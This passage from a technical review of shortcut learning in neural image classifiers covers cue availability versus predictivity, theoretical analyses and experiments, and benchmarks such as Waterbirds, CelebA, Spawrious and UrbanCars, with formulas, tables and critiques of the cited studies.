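Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, extended the same idea from lists of numbers to drawn shapes and then photographs. They separate a cue's predictivity from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A cue is highly available if networks use it more than its predictivity justifies.

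### Predictivity, availability and shortcut bias

Each synthetic example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut cue and $z_c$ for the core cue. The experimenters draw both from a normal distribution that depends on the label:

$$\begin{bmatrix}z_s\\ z_c\end{bmatrix}\Big|\,y\ \sim\ \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix}y\mu_s\\ y\mu_c\end{bmatrix},\begin{bmatrix}1&\sigma_{sc}\\ \sigma_{sc}&1\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

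The predictivity of cue $i$ is the probability that its sign matches the label, and the mean $\mu_i$ controls it:

$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big),\qquad \mu_i=\sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2\rho_i-1).$$

A predictivity of 90% needs a mean of 1.28, and 85% needs 1.04.

The network never sees $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

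where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factor $\alpha_i$ is the cue's amplification. Doubling it makes the cue twice as large in the input but no more reliable, so the experimenters can change availability and predictivity separately. They also varied a second kind of availability, called nesting, by passing a cue through layers of a random network so that it is harder to recover. Nesting is closer to what the slab experiments measured.

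To see what a trained network relies on, they give it $n=900$ test examples that cover a grid of values of $z_s$ and $z_c$. With $\hat{y}_j$ equal to 1 if the model puts example $j$ in the positive class and 0 if not, its reliance on the shortcut is

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_j \hat{y}_j\operatorname{sign}(z_{s,j})\Big|-\Big|\sum_j \hat{y}_j\operatorname{sign}(z_{c,j})\Big|\right).$$

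This is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core cue. Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible, since it does carry information. With predictivities of 85% and 90% and the paper's usual $\sigma_{sc}$ of 0.6, the best possible rule still uses the shortcut, at about 40% of the core cue's weight. Shortcut bias is therefore the difference from the best classifier:

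$$\text{bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

### Larger cues win in synthetic data

In the main experiments, the core cue had a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut had a predictivity of 90% or less. The networks had eight layers of 128 units. When both cues were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive.

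On the same data, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias than shallower ones, and networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) had a larger bias than otherwise identical linear networks. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Networks also relied more on cues with less nesting.

Hermann and colleagues next turned the two hidden numbers into pictures. Each image contained a circle and a square in random positions. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut, the square's colour encoded the core cue, and the area of each shape set its cue's availability. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from random weights. When the two cues were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew as they enlarged the circle to as much as five times its original area. At four times the area, the network was biased towards the circle even when the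 circle was less predictive than the square.

This may explain failures on Waterbirds, where the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird. Area, unlike a slab count, can be measured in a photograph.

### The theorem about ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues also prove, under several approximations, that ReLU networks are biased towards available cues and linear networks are not. The networks have two layers and are so wide that training behaves like regression with a fixed measure of similarity between examples, the neural tangent kernel. The proof assumes that examples vary very little within each class. For ReLU networks, it also replaces part of the kernel with a quadratic, $\frac{815}{3072}(1+u)^2$, where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between two inputs.

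Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two amplifications. The proof rescales one cue slightly and asks how well the new prediction function lines up with the old one. The sensitivity $\zeta_i$ is a derivative of this alignment with respect to the scale of cue $i$. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network, they are equal for the first eight derivatives and differ at the ninth:

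$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=5670\,\frac{(p_1p_2)^8\,(p_1^2-p_2^2)}{(p_1^2+p_2^2)^9},$$

where $p_i=a_i\mu_i$ is the amplification of cue $i$ times its mean. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product. By this formula, a shortcut with 85% predictivity overtakes a core cue with 90% once its amplification is 1.24 times as large.

The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. If rescaling a cue turns the vector $(p_1,p_2)$ by a small angle $\varphi$, the definitions imply that the alignment falls by about $\varphi^8/512$. For two equal cues, enlarging one by 10% changes the alignment by less than one part in a trillion. The large biases in the experiments must depend on something this calculation leaves out.

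"Unbiased" also has a narrow meaning for linear networks here. Their prediction function in the theorem is proportional to

$$a_1^2\mu_1z_1+a_2^2\mu_2z_2,$$

so a cue amplified threefold contributes nine times as much as an equally predictive one, just as in the two-cue linear model without counterexamples. Rescaling a cue changes only the overall size of this function, which the alignment ignores. The assumption of little variation within classes matters too, because it makes both cues almost perfect. In the experiments, the cues were often wrong, so there was a single best linear rule, and rescaling an input does not change what that rule predicts. This probably explains why the linear networks in the experiments had little bias.

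### Birds, faces and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from random weights on 1,200 images from the Waterbirds dataset. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose sharply on test images where the two cues agreed and fell sharply where they disagreed. The accuracy of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which weighs each cue by its reliability, would have changed far less.

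They found the same pattern on CelebA, using a different task from the usual one. The label was whether annotators had called the person attractive, and the other cue was whether the person was smiling. This is a less clear shortcut, because a smile may have influenced the annotators' opinions.

Because the networks used the background and the smile more than predictivity can explain, the paper concludes that these cues are more available than the core cues. On photographs, availability is therefore partly inferred from the excess reliance it is meant to explain. The synthetic experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters set the amplification before training.

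The Bayes-optimal comparison also assumes that a classifier can recognise the bird as reliably as the dataset's labels allow, which a network trained from random weights is unlikely to learn to do from 1,200 pictures. If a network could identify only 75% of birds and the background was right 90% of the time, its best choice would be to follow the background when the two disagreed. Its excess reliance on the background would then come from how hard birds are to learn. That difficulty is a kind of availability, but it isn't evidence that the network favours the background over a cue it has already learned.

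To test availability more directly, Hermann and colleagues edited the training images. They varied the size of the bird, removed one to eight of the nine squares of a grid over the background, turned the background grey, blurred it, or added noise. They measured accuracy on images where the bird and the background did not match, over at least 500 training runs for each type of edit.

Accuracy rose when the bird was larger and when the background was smaller, grey, blurred or noisy. Maps of the pixels that affected the output fit this result. A network trained with the birds at 40% size seemed to rely mainly on the background, while one trained with them at 80% seemed to rely mainly on the bird.

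These edits partly answer the charge of circularity, because the experimenters chose them before seeing what the network used, and the synthetic work had predicted the effect of area. Greying the background is the cleanest edit because it doesn't change the bird. Enlarging the bird covers more of the background but also makes the beak and feet easier to see. Heavy blurring or removing most of the background can make it impossible to tell whether the scene is land or water, which lowers the cue's predictivity as well as its availability.

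The experimenters repeated the edits with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the edits affected its reliance on the background, though pretraining helped overall. They froze the network and trained only a new final layer rather than fine-tuning it. That layer is a linear classifier, the kind of model that had shown little bias on synthetic data, so any remaining bias must depend largely on how the frozen features represent birds and backgrounds. Holstege and colleagues' whitening results also showed that the scale of frozen features can determine which cue a linear classifier uses.

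### Boolean tasks of graded complexity

A cue's difficulty can depend on the computation it requires as well as its area, as in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024). Each input in that paper is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s. One set of positions determines the core cue, a separate set determines the shortcut, and the rest are irrelevant.

In their first task, both cues are parities, meaning the product of all the numbers in a set. Changing any single number flips the answer, so a network gets no partial credit for using only some of them. The time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with the size of the set. The second task uses staircase functions, which depend on the sign of

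$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d.$$

Here a network can learn the short terms first and build on them, so the learning time grows only polynomially with $d$. In both tasks, the experimenters can gradually increase the shortcut's complexity to nearly that of the core cue.

In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained on a constant supply of new examples, simpler shortcuts and higher correlation strengths delayed learning of the core cue. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core cue caused some delay. Correlation strength had little effect until it exceeded about 80%, when its effect became large.

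A short calculation shows where much of the delay comes from. Let $\lambda$ be the correlation strength, and suppose the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible but nothing about the core cue. It then gives the shortcut's answer a probability of $\lambda$. On the share $\lambda$ of examples where the cues agree, the remaining gradient is proportional to $1-\lambda$. On the other $1-\lambda$, it is proportional to $\lambda$. Both groups push the core cue in the right direction, and their combined push is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ when the cues are uncorrelated. The core cue's gradient therefore shrinks by a factor of

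$$4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

This is 0.19 at a correlation of 95% and 0.04 at 99%. It reaches zero only at 100%, which fits the sharp change Kirichenko and colleagues saw on Dominoes when they removed the last counterexamples.

Networks that kept receiving new examples eventually learned the core cue perfectly, even at 99%. On limited datasets, the delay in learning it worsened final performance. This may be why the noisy slab networks never switched to the complex cues, since they had a fixed training set they could memorise.

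Qiu and colleagues compared these learning curves with those on image datasets. On Dominoes, Waterbirds and coloured digits, a network's answers first followed the shortcut closely and later shifted to the core cue, as they had with parities of very different complexity. Refitting the final layer helped most during the early phase, as it did in the Boolean tasks. On staircases and a harder Dominoes set that pairs cats and dogs with trucks and cars, the network learned both cues at the same time. Methods that find counterexamples from an early network's mistakes did badly there, because those mistakes no longer revealed the shortcut. Popular benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how clearly networks learn simple cues first.

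Only the Dominoes experiments varied the shortcut's difficulty on real images. The core cue was always car versus truck, and the shortcut was zero versus one, seven versus nine, or dress versus coat. A harder shortcut did less damage, as the Boolean results predict. But pretrained networks were much less affected by the shortcut's difficulty or the correlation strength, and they relied little on the shortcut throughout training. On Waterbirds, networks trained from random weights did not learn the core cue at all. The ordering from synthetic data seems to carry over to images when networks are trained from scratch, and to weaken with pretraining.

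Qiu and colleagues used CelebA to test another of their findings, that a network learns the two cues with separate groups of units. They refitted the final layer to predict each cue and counted the units with large weights.

| Dataset | Units for the core cue | Units for the shortcut | Units for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

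The overlap is no smaller than expected by chance, so it does not show that training separated the cues, although the researchers take it as evidence of separation. Pairs of groups of these sizes drawn at random from the 2,048 final features of a ResNet-50 would share about three, five and ten units. The evidence is much better in the Boolean networks, where each unit's weights show directly which inputs it uses.

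### The effect of the learning rate

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) varied the learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training. If a cue's availability were fixed, training details such as the learning rate would not change which cue wins.

On parities, coloured digits and a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, larger learning rates made networks rely more on the core cue, as long as training stayed stable. The learning rate changed accuracy on balanced test data by as much as 50%. On coloured digits, the gap between the best and worst rates was about 4 points for a simple fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50.

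They fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, a newer kind of image classifier, on photographs, starting from ImageNet weights. Larger learning rates improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and results on Waterbirds were similar. The effect had the same direction on synthetic and natural images, and in a pretrained network. The main plots rescale each measure to its own range, so they do not show whether the effect was as large on photographs.

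Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Large steps make a network's weights and raw scores grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut. Suppose 5% of examples are counterexamples and the network follows the shortcut with a margin of 2. Each ordinary example then has a cross-entropy loss of 0.13 and each counterexample a loss of 2.13, so counterexamples make up 47% of the total loss. At a margin of 4, they make up 92%. The network in effect trains on a reweighted dataset in which the rare examples dominate. In ResNet-18, counterexamples' peak share of the loss during training correlated very strongly with final accuracy on balanced data.

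On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where nobody had planted a shortcut, networks trained with larger learning rates were more accurate and depended less on background pixels. The benefits extended to ImageNet. This suggests that ordinary photographs contain many weak shortcuts, but the evidence is indirect because it relies on attribution maps and automatic segmentation of the background.

### Availability measured from the tangent kernel

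A measure that works on any labelled images would make it possible to compare synthetic and natural data directly. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose one based on the neural tangent kernel. For $n$ training images, the kernel is an $n\times n$ table $K$, whose entries show how much a small training step on one image changes the output for another. Its eigenvectors are patterns of labels across the training set, and a network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues fastest. If $g$ is the list of labels that a cue would assign, its availability is

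$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^{T}Kg}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the table. The value is high when the cue's labels match the patterns that the network learns fastest. In digit images with a small patch in one corner as the shortcut, availability rose as the patch grew from one pixel to a seven-by-seven square, which agrees with the experiments on area.

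The measure also ranked the shortcut above the true label on photographs. The table shows the difference in availability after 1,000 training steps. The digit experiments used small fully connected networks, and the photograph experiments used a pretrained ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Difference, cross-entropy loss | Difference, squared-error loss | Training labels on which shortcut and truth differ |
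|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 5.0% |
| Patched digits | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 | 5.0% |
| Waterbirds | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 1.3% |
| CelebA | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 | 0.9% |

The spread for Waterbirds with cross-entropy is three times the difference. That spread may be a misprint, since Lim and colleagues write that the shortcut label was consistently ahead.

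The last column shows a larger difficulty with the photographs, because the experimenters built the shortcut label from the trained network's most common prediction in each group, not simply from the background or gender. The label therefore comes from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. On Waterbirds, the shortcut label is "waterbird" only for a waterbird on water, so it differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land. They measured availability on 500 training images, of which perhaps six would have had different labels. A small difference in availability is unsurprising, and one cannot compare its size with the result for coloured digits.

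The availability measure failed when they used the background as the label. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on Waterbirds images with smaller birds. Its test predictions were closest to the background label, but that label had a lower availability than the true one. This happened because most of the training images show landbirds, so the network first learned to answer "landbird" every time. That answer is closer to the true label than to the background label.

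Results were more encouraging on photographs of dogs and cats in which fur colour was the shortcut. The measured order of availability matched the network's behaviour both with and without pretraining. In a ResNet-18 with random weights, the shortcut label had the higher availability and the network relied on it. After ImageNet pretraining, both results reversed. The third view predicts this reversal because ImageNet contains many dogs and cats.

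Lim and colleagues also question the assumption in Hermann and colleagues' theorem that examples vary little within a class. They analyse a linear network trained on clusters of examples, such as waterbirds on water. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length $m$, the weight on cluster $k$'s direction has size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k m}{V+\pi_k m^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. When $V$ is close to zero, this is $1/m$ for large and small clusters alike. With $m=1$ and $V=0.5$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. Real photographs vary a great deal within each group, so a theory that ignores this variation misses one reason why common combinations dominate rare ones.

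### When more data changes the winning cue

The compression account from Marty and colleagues makes a more precise prediction, the number of training examples at which a network should switch cues. The total cost of using a cue is the bits needed to describe the rule, $L$, plus the bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained, $d$, for each of $N$ examples. Setting the totals for a shortcut and a core cue equal gives the switching point:

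$$N^{*}=\frac{L_{\text{core}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{d_{\text{shortcut}}-d_{\text{core}}}.$$

Suppose the core cue is perfect but takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 75% of the time, it leaves 0.81 bits per label unexplained, so using the core cue saves bits overall after about 2,500 examples. That threshold rises to about 7,000 examples if the shortcut is right 95% of the time and about 25,000 at 99%, and if there are no counterexamples to the shortcut, the core cue never saves bits.

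Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with the digit's shape as the core cue and its colour as a shortcut. They estimated each cue's description length from how quickly a network learned it in isolation, then trained new networks on different amounts of data. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on shape when trained on larger ones.

A second experiment had the opposite result. The labels were wrong for 15% of the digits, and the relation between colour and label differed between two equally common environments. A pattern of pixels at the edge of each image revealed the environment, but a network had to memorise 50 patterns per environment to use this cue. Networks relied on shape when trained on moderate amounts of data, but with more data they learned the patterns and switched to colour combined with environment, which predicted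 the training labels better. More data can therefore move a network away from the core cue if a complex shortcut is more predictive.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across different settings of noise and complexity. The networks switched more gradually than the theory implies, since they could use both cues for a while.

This is the most accurate quantitative prediction among these studies, but there is no natural-image result to compare it with. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers, because estimating the cost of each cue requires training many networks from scratch.

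The group sizes in Waterbirds and CelebA allow a rough check. Knowing the background in Waterbirds leaves about 1,200 bits of uncertainty about the 4,795 training labels, so a rule for recognising birds is worth learning only if it takes fewer extra bits than that. In CelebA, knowing a person's gender leaves about 85,000 bits of uncertainty about the labels, so learning to recognise hair colour can save far more bits. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that, for networks trained from random weights, refitting the final layer worked far better on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

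Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex rules, because the network has already learned much of the structure they need. A pretrained network could then switch to the core cue with much less data. That would explain why the same 4,795 Waterbirds images are enough for a network with ImageNet weights, but nobody has measured the description lengths of "bird" and "background" before and after pretraining.

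## What Waterbirds, CelebA and Spawrious can and cannot show

Most of the evidence from photographs so far comes from Waterbirds and CelebA. Each has two classes of very unequal size and a single labelled shortcut. Later benchmarks change some of these conditions. Spawrious has balanced classes and tests networks on combinations of class and shortcut that were absent from training. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, and SpuriVerse starts from a commercial model's mistakes on real photographs.

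### Four breeds in six settings

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) designed *Spawrious* to be a harder benchmark than Waterbirds, where group DRO already reached 90.5% accuracy on the worst group. Its 152,064 pictures show bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis in six settings: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. The researchers generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using prompts that also varied the dog's fur, the dog's pose and the time of day. They then captioned each picture with a second model and discarded those whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog".

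In Spawrious, the dog's breed is the core cue and the background is the shortcut. In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own usual background. In the many-to-many versions, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. Both kinds come in Easy, Medium and Hard versions. Lynch and colleagues have no theory of what makes a version hard, and graded the versions by how badly standard training did on them.

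The one-to-one Hard version works like this:

| Breed | Usual background in training | Background in the test | Breed usually seen there in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Dachshund |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Labrador |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Corgi |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Bulldog |

In one of the two sets of training pictures, 97% of each breed's pictures have its usual background, and in the other 87% do. The rest show a beach, with equal numbers for all four breeds. A classifier that used only the background would correctly label the 92% of pictures across both sets that have the usual background and, by guessing, a quarter of the other 8%, for a total of about 94%. It would score 0% on the test, where every dog appears against another breed's usual background.

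In the training data for the many-to-many Hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on the beach and in snow, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in the desert. The test data swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. A classifier that relied only on the background would again score 0%, because it would always choose between the wrong two breeds.

By the same reasoning, a background-only classifier would score 0% on one-to-one Easy and on the other two many-to-many versions. In one-to-one Medium, the test corgis stand in snow, which never appears in training, so the classifier could score anything from 0% to 25%, depending on which breed it assigns to snow.

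### Partial reliance on the background

Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned two ImageNet-pretrained networks in the standard way. On new pictures with the training backgrounds, accuracy was 98% to 99%.

| Version | Background-only classifier | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one Easy | 0% | 72.2% | 77.5% |
| One-to-one Medium | 0–25% | 69.9% | 76.6% |
| One-to-one Hard | 0% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
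| Many-to-many Easy | 0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Many-to-many Medium | 0% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Many-to-many Hard | 0% | 47.0% | 58.7% |

Accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 50 points when the backgrounds changed, so the networks probably relied heavily on the background. The errors on one-to-one Hard support this, because the most common was labelling a dachshund as a labrador, and the test dachshunds appear in snow, as the labradors did in training. But there was no control network trained on balanced backgrounds, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar combinations of breed and background rather than a learned shortcut.

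The Spawrious networks also relied only partly on the background. They classified about half to five sixths of the test pictures correctly, though the background pointed to the wrong answer in nearly all of them. By contrast, networks trained from random weights on Dominoes with no counterexamples scored 0% in their worst group. Pretraining probably helped the Spawrious networks, since ImageNet has more than a hundred categories of dog.

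Spawrious also makes it harder for a network to ignore the core cue. In the original MNIST-CIFAR, the digit alone gives perfect training accuracy. In the many-to-many versions of Spawrious, the background cannot separate a bulldog from a dachshund, so the network has to use the dog. In the one-to-one versions, it has to do so for the pictures on the shared background. So no version of Spawrious reproduces the condition under which networks completely ignored the photograph in MNIST-CIFAR. The Waterbirds set without counterexamples comes closer, and a pretrained network still used the bird there.

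The many-to-many results also show that accuracy depends heavily on which backgrounds serve as the shortcut. Once standard training pools the two training sets, the three versions have the same pairs of breeds and the same correlation strength. Only the backgrounds differ, but ResNet-50's accuracy ranges from 53.1% to 83.8%. This fits the idea that some backgrounds are more available than others, although nobody has measured their availability separately.

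None of the five specialised training methods in the study solved the benchmark. With ResNet-50, the best method raised average accuracy from 70.2% to 77.5%, and group DRO reached only 72.6%. The test combinations never appear in the training pictures, so reweighting those pictures cannot provide counterexamples like those in Waterbirds.

### Stronger networks on the same pictures

Better pretraining has raised the scores unevenly. *$A^2$* (2026), a study of how vision transformers locate objects, reports results on the two Hard versions for DINOv2, pretrained on unlabeled images, and OpenCLIP, pretrained to match images with captions.

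| Network | One-to-one Hard | Many-to-many Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 21 million parameters | 80.5% | 66.6% |
| DINOv2, 86 million | 78.8% | 73.4% |
| DINOv2, 300 million | 80.8% | 81.9% |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 | 71.0% | 50.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, zero-shot | 89.8% | 92.4% |

In zero-shot use, OpenCLIP compares a picture with a text description of each breed and needs no labelled training pictures. It recognised the breeds well this way, which also suggests that most of the generated dogs look like the breeds they are meant to show. A classifier built on the same network scored 42 points lower on many-to-many Hard. The network could evidently tell the breeds apart, so the low score came from how the classifier learned to use it. This further supports the view that networks underweight a core cue they represent.

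Zero-shot classification complicates the comparison because it removes some of the ambiguity that makes Spawrious difficult. The text prompt names the breed, while the training labels fit both the breed and, to a large extent, the background. Spawrious's images also come from Stable Diffusion, which learned from captioned pictures, so they may suit a caption-trained network particularly well.

Cropping out much of the scenery also helped. In *$A^2$*, adding small crops chosen with the network's own attention raised the smallest DINOv2 network to 91.0% and 82.4%. Random crops gave 38.2% and 22.1%, so the benefit depended on choosing the right part of the picture.

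### Class imbalance in the older benchmarks

Lynch and colleagues made the classes in Spawrious equal in size because they thought imbalance explained most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA. They cite *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) for this claim.

Imbalance between groups could matter in both CelebA and Waterbirds. Among men in CelebA's training set, non-blond outnumbers blond by 48 to 1. The ratio is 5.7 to 1 across the whole training set, so class imbalance accounts for a factor of 5.7 and being a man for the remaining factor of 8.4. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 on land backgrounds, with class imbalance accounting for a factor of 3.3 and the background for a factor of 19. In both datasets the worst group belongs to the rarer class, so class imbalance and the shortcut both make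 it smaller, but the shortcut has the larger effect.

The results agree with this arithmetic better than with the claim that class balancing removes most of the difficulty. Idrissi and colleagues measured the worst-group accuracy of ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s under several ways of balancing the data.

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.7% | 85.5% |
| Classes reweighted | 82.9% | 86.1% |
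| Larger class cut to the size of the smaller | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Groups reweighted | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| Larger groups cut to the size of the smallest | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% |

Reweighting the classes raised worst-group accuracy by only 3.2 points on CelebA and 0.6 on Waterbirds. The gain was larger on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where accuracy on the worst group rose from 61.3% to 67.5%. Class imbalance is therefore a small part of the explanation on the two image benchmarks once training is well tuned.

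The tuning made a bigger difference. Standard training scored 79.7% on CelebA in this study, compared with 40% to 47% in the other studies. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, standard training's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets. Someone who did not know about the shortcut could not have tuned for worst-group accuracy. CelebA scores therefore partly reflect how the researchers selected the network, and a high score may depend on knowledge that ordinary developers lack.

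The best Waterbirds result, 89.1%, came from cutting every group to the size of the smallest, which left 56 images in each and 224 in total. A pretrained network needs very little data to learn this task, so Waterbirds is a weak test of whether a shortcut prevents a network from learning a core cue.

### How typical the benchmarks are

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked how far a shortcut accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark. They trained one model in the standard way and another with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group. They then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct labels $Y$ of the worst test group's inputs $X$:

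$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{reweighted model})}{P(Y\mid X,\ \text{standard model})}.$$

A high $K$ means discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. It was also 1.32 for a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, so the result does not depend on water backgrounds specifically.

Some collections of natural photographs, in which nobody had planted a strong correlation, scored much lower. MetaShift, which contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, scored 0.18, and NICO++, which has objects in varied contexts, scored −0.47. The best of 22 methods still reached only 37.8% in NICO++'s worst group, so the dataset's difficulty must come mostly from something other than the labelled shortcut.

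CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, is an exception to this pattern, with a $K$ of 1.35. But weighting by group also balances the classes, so $K$ cannot distinguish the effect of a shortcut from that of class imbalance. The most successful method on CheXpert was a loss function that balances classes, which suggests that imbalance contributed.

Waterbirds and CelebA passed all the tests that Bell and colleagues set for a valid benchmark, and are reasonable datasets for comparing remedies for a known, strong shortcut. They cannot show how often such shortcuts occur, because researchers chose or built them to contain one. The same is true of Spawrious, whose difficulty levels depend on how often standard training failed.

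Remedies also rank differently across benchmarks. In the published results that Bell and colleagues analysed, methods' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. A remedy's success on Waterbirds is therefore limited evidence that it works on natural images in general.

### Two shortcuts at once

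Ordinary photographs can contain several cues that predict the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study this. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object serve as shortcuts, and each can also be urban (an alley, a fire hydrant) or country (a forest road, a cow). Each shortcut independently matches the label in 95% of training images, so both match in 90.25% and neither does in 0.25%.

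A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way was 97.6% accurate on the training mix. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background disagreed with the label and by 11.2 when only the object did. When both disagreed, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the two separate losses combined.

Additive scores, like those on Waterbirds, could produce this pattern. Suppose the car adds $v$ to the score for the right label, and the background and object add $b$ and $o$ when they match that label but subtract the same amounts when they mislead. If only the background misleads, the score is $v+o-b$, and the two shortcuts largely cancel if they are about equally strong. If both mislead, the score is $v-b-o$, which can be well below zero even when $v$ is larger than either $b$ or $o$ alone. A network can therefore seem fairly robust when a test changes only one shortcut at a time.

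Li and colleagues then gave labels for one or both shortcuts to several training methods. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in points, from its level on the training mix.

| Method | Shortcut labels | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
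| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Suppressing one shortcut made the network rely more on the other. Each of these methods still helped overall, because it reduced the loss when both shortcuts were misleading. Last-layer retraining helped much less here than on Waterbirds, even with labels for both shortcuts. There may have been too few images of the rarest combinations to fit a good final layer, or the features may represent the cars less well. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

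Methods for finding a shortcut without labels had a related problem. After one pass through the training data, the network's answers matched the background on 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object on 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. A method that relies on the network's mistakes early in training therefore identifies mainly one shortcut, and which one depends on how long the network has trained.

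Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many of the training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. The average predicted probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the overall drop probably has another cause, such as the writing obscuring the object. The carton result is still good evidence that a network can learn an arbitrary shortcut from ordinary web photographs.

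The number of shortcuts can also change a conclusion about scale. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models zero-shot. The rank correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA but only 0.05 on UrbanCars. These models had not trained on either benchmark's correlations, so low accuracy may reflect associations from pretraining or difficulty in recognising the cars. The two datasets also differ in much more than the number of shortcuts. Still, the CelebA results alone would have supported a more hopeful conclusion about larger models.

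### Shortcuts found from a model's mistakes

In all these benchmarks except the watermark test, researchers chose the shortcut in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's errors instead. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as ones a shortcut might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. One example is a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, which can lead a model to answer that it is raining.

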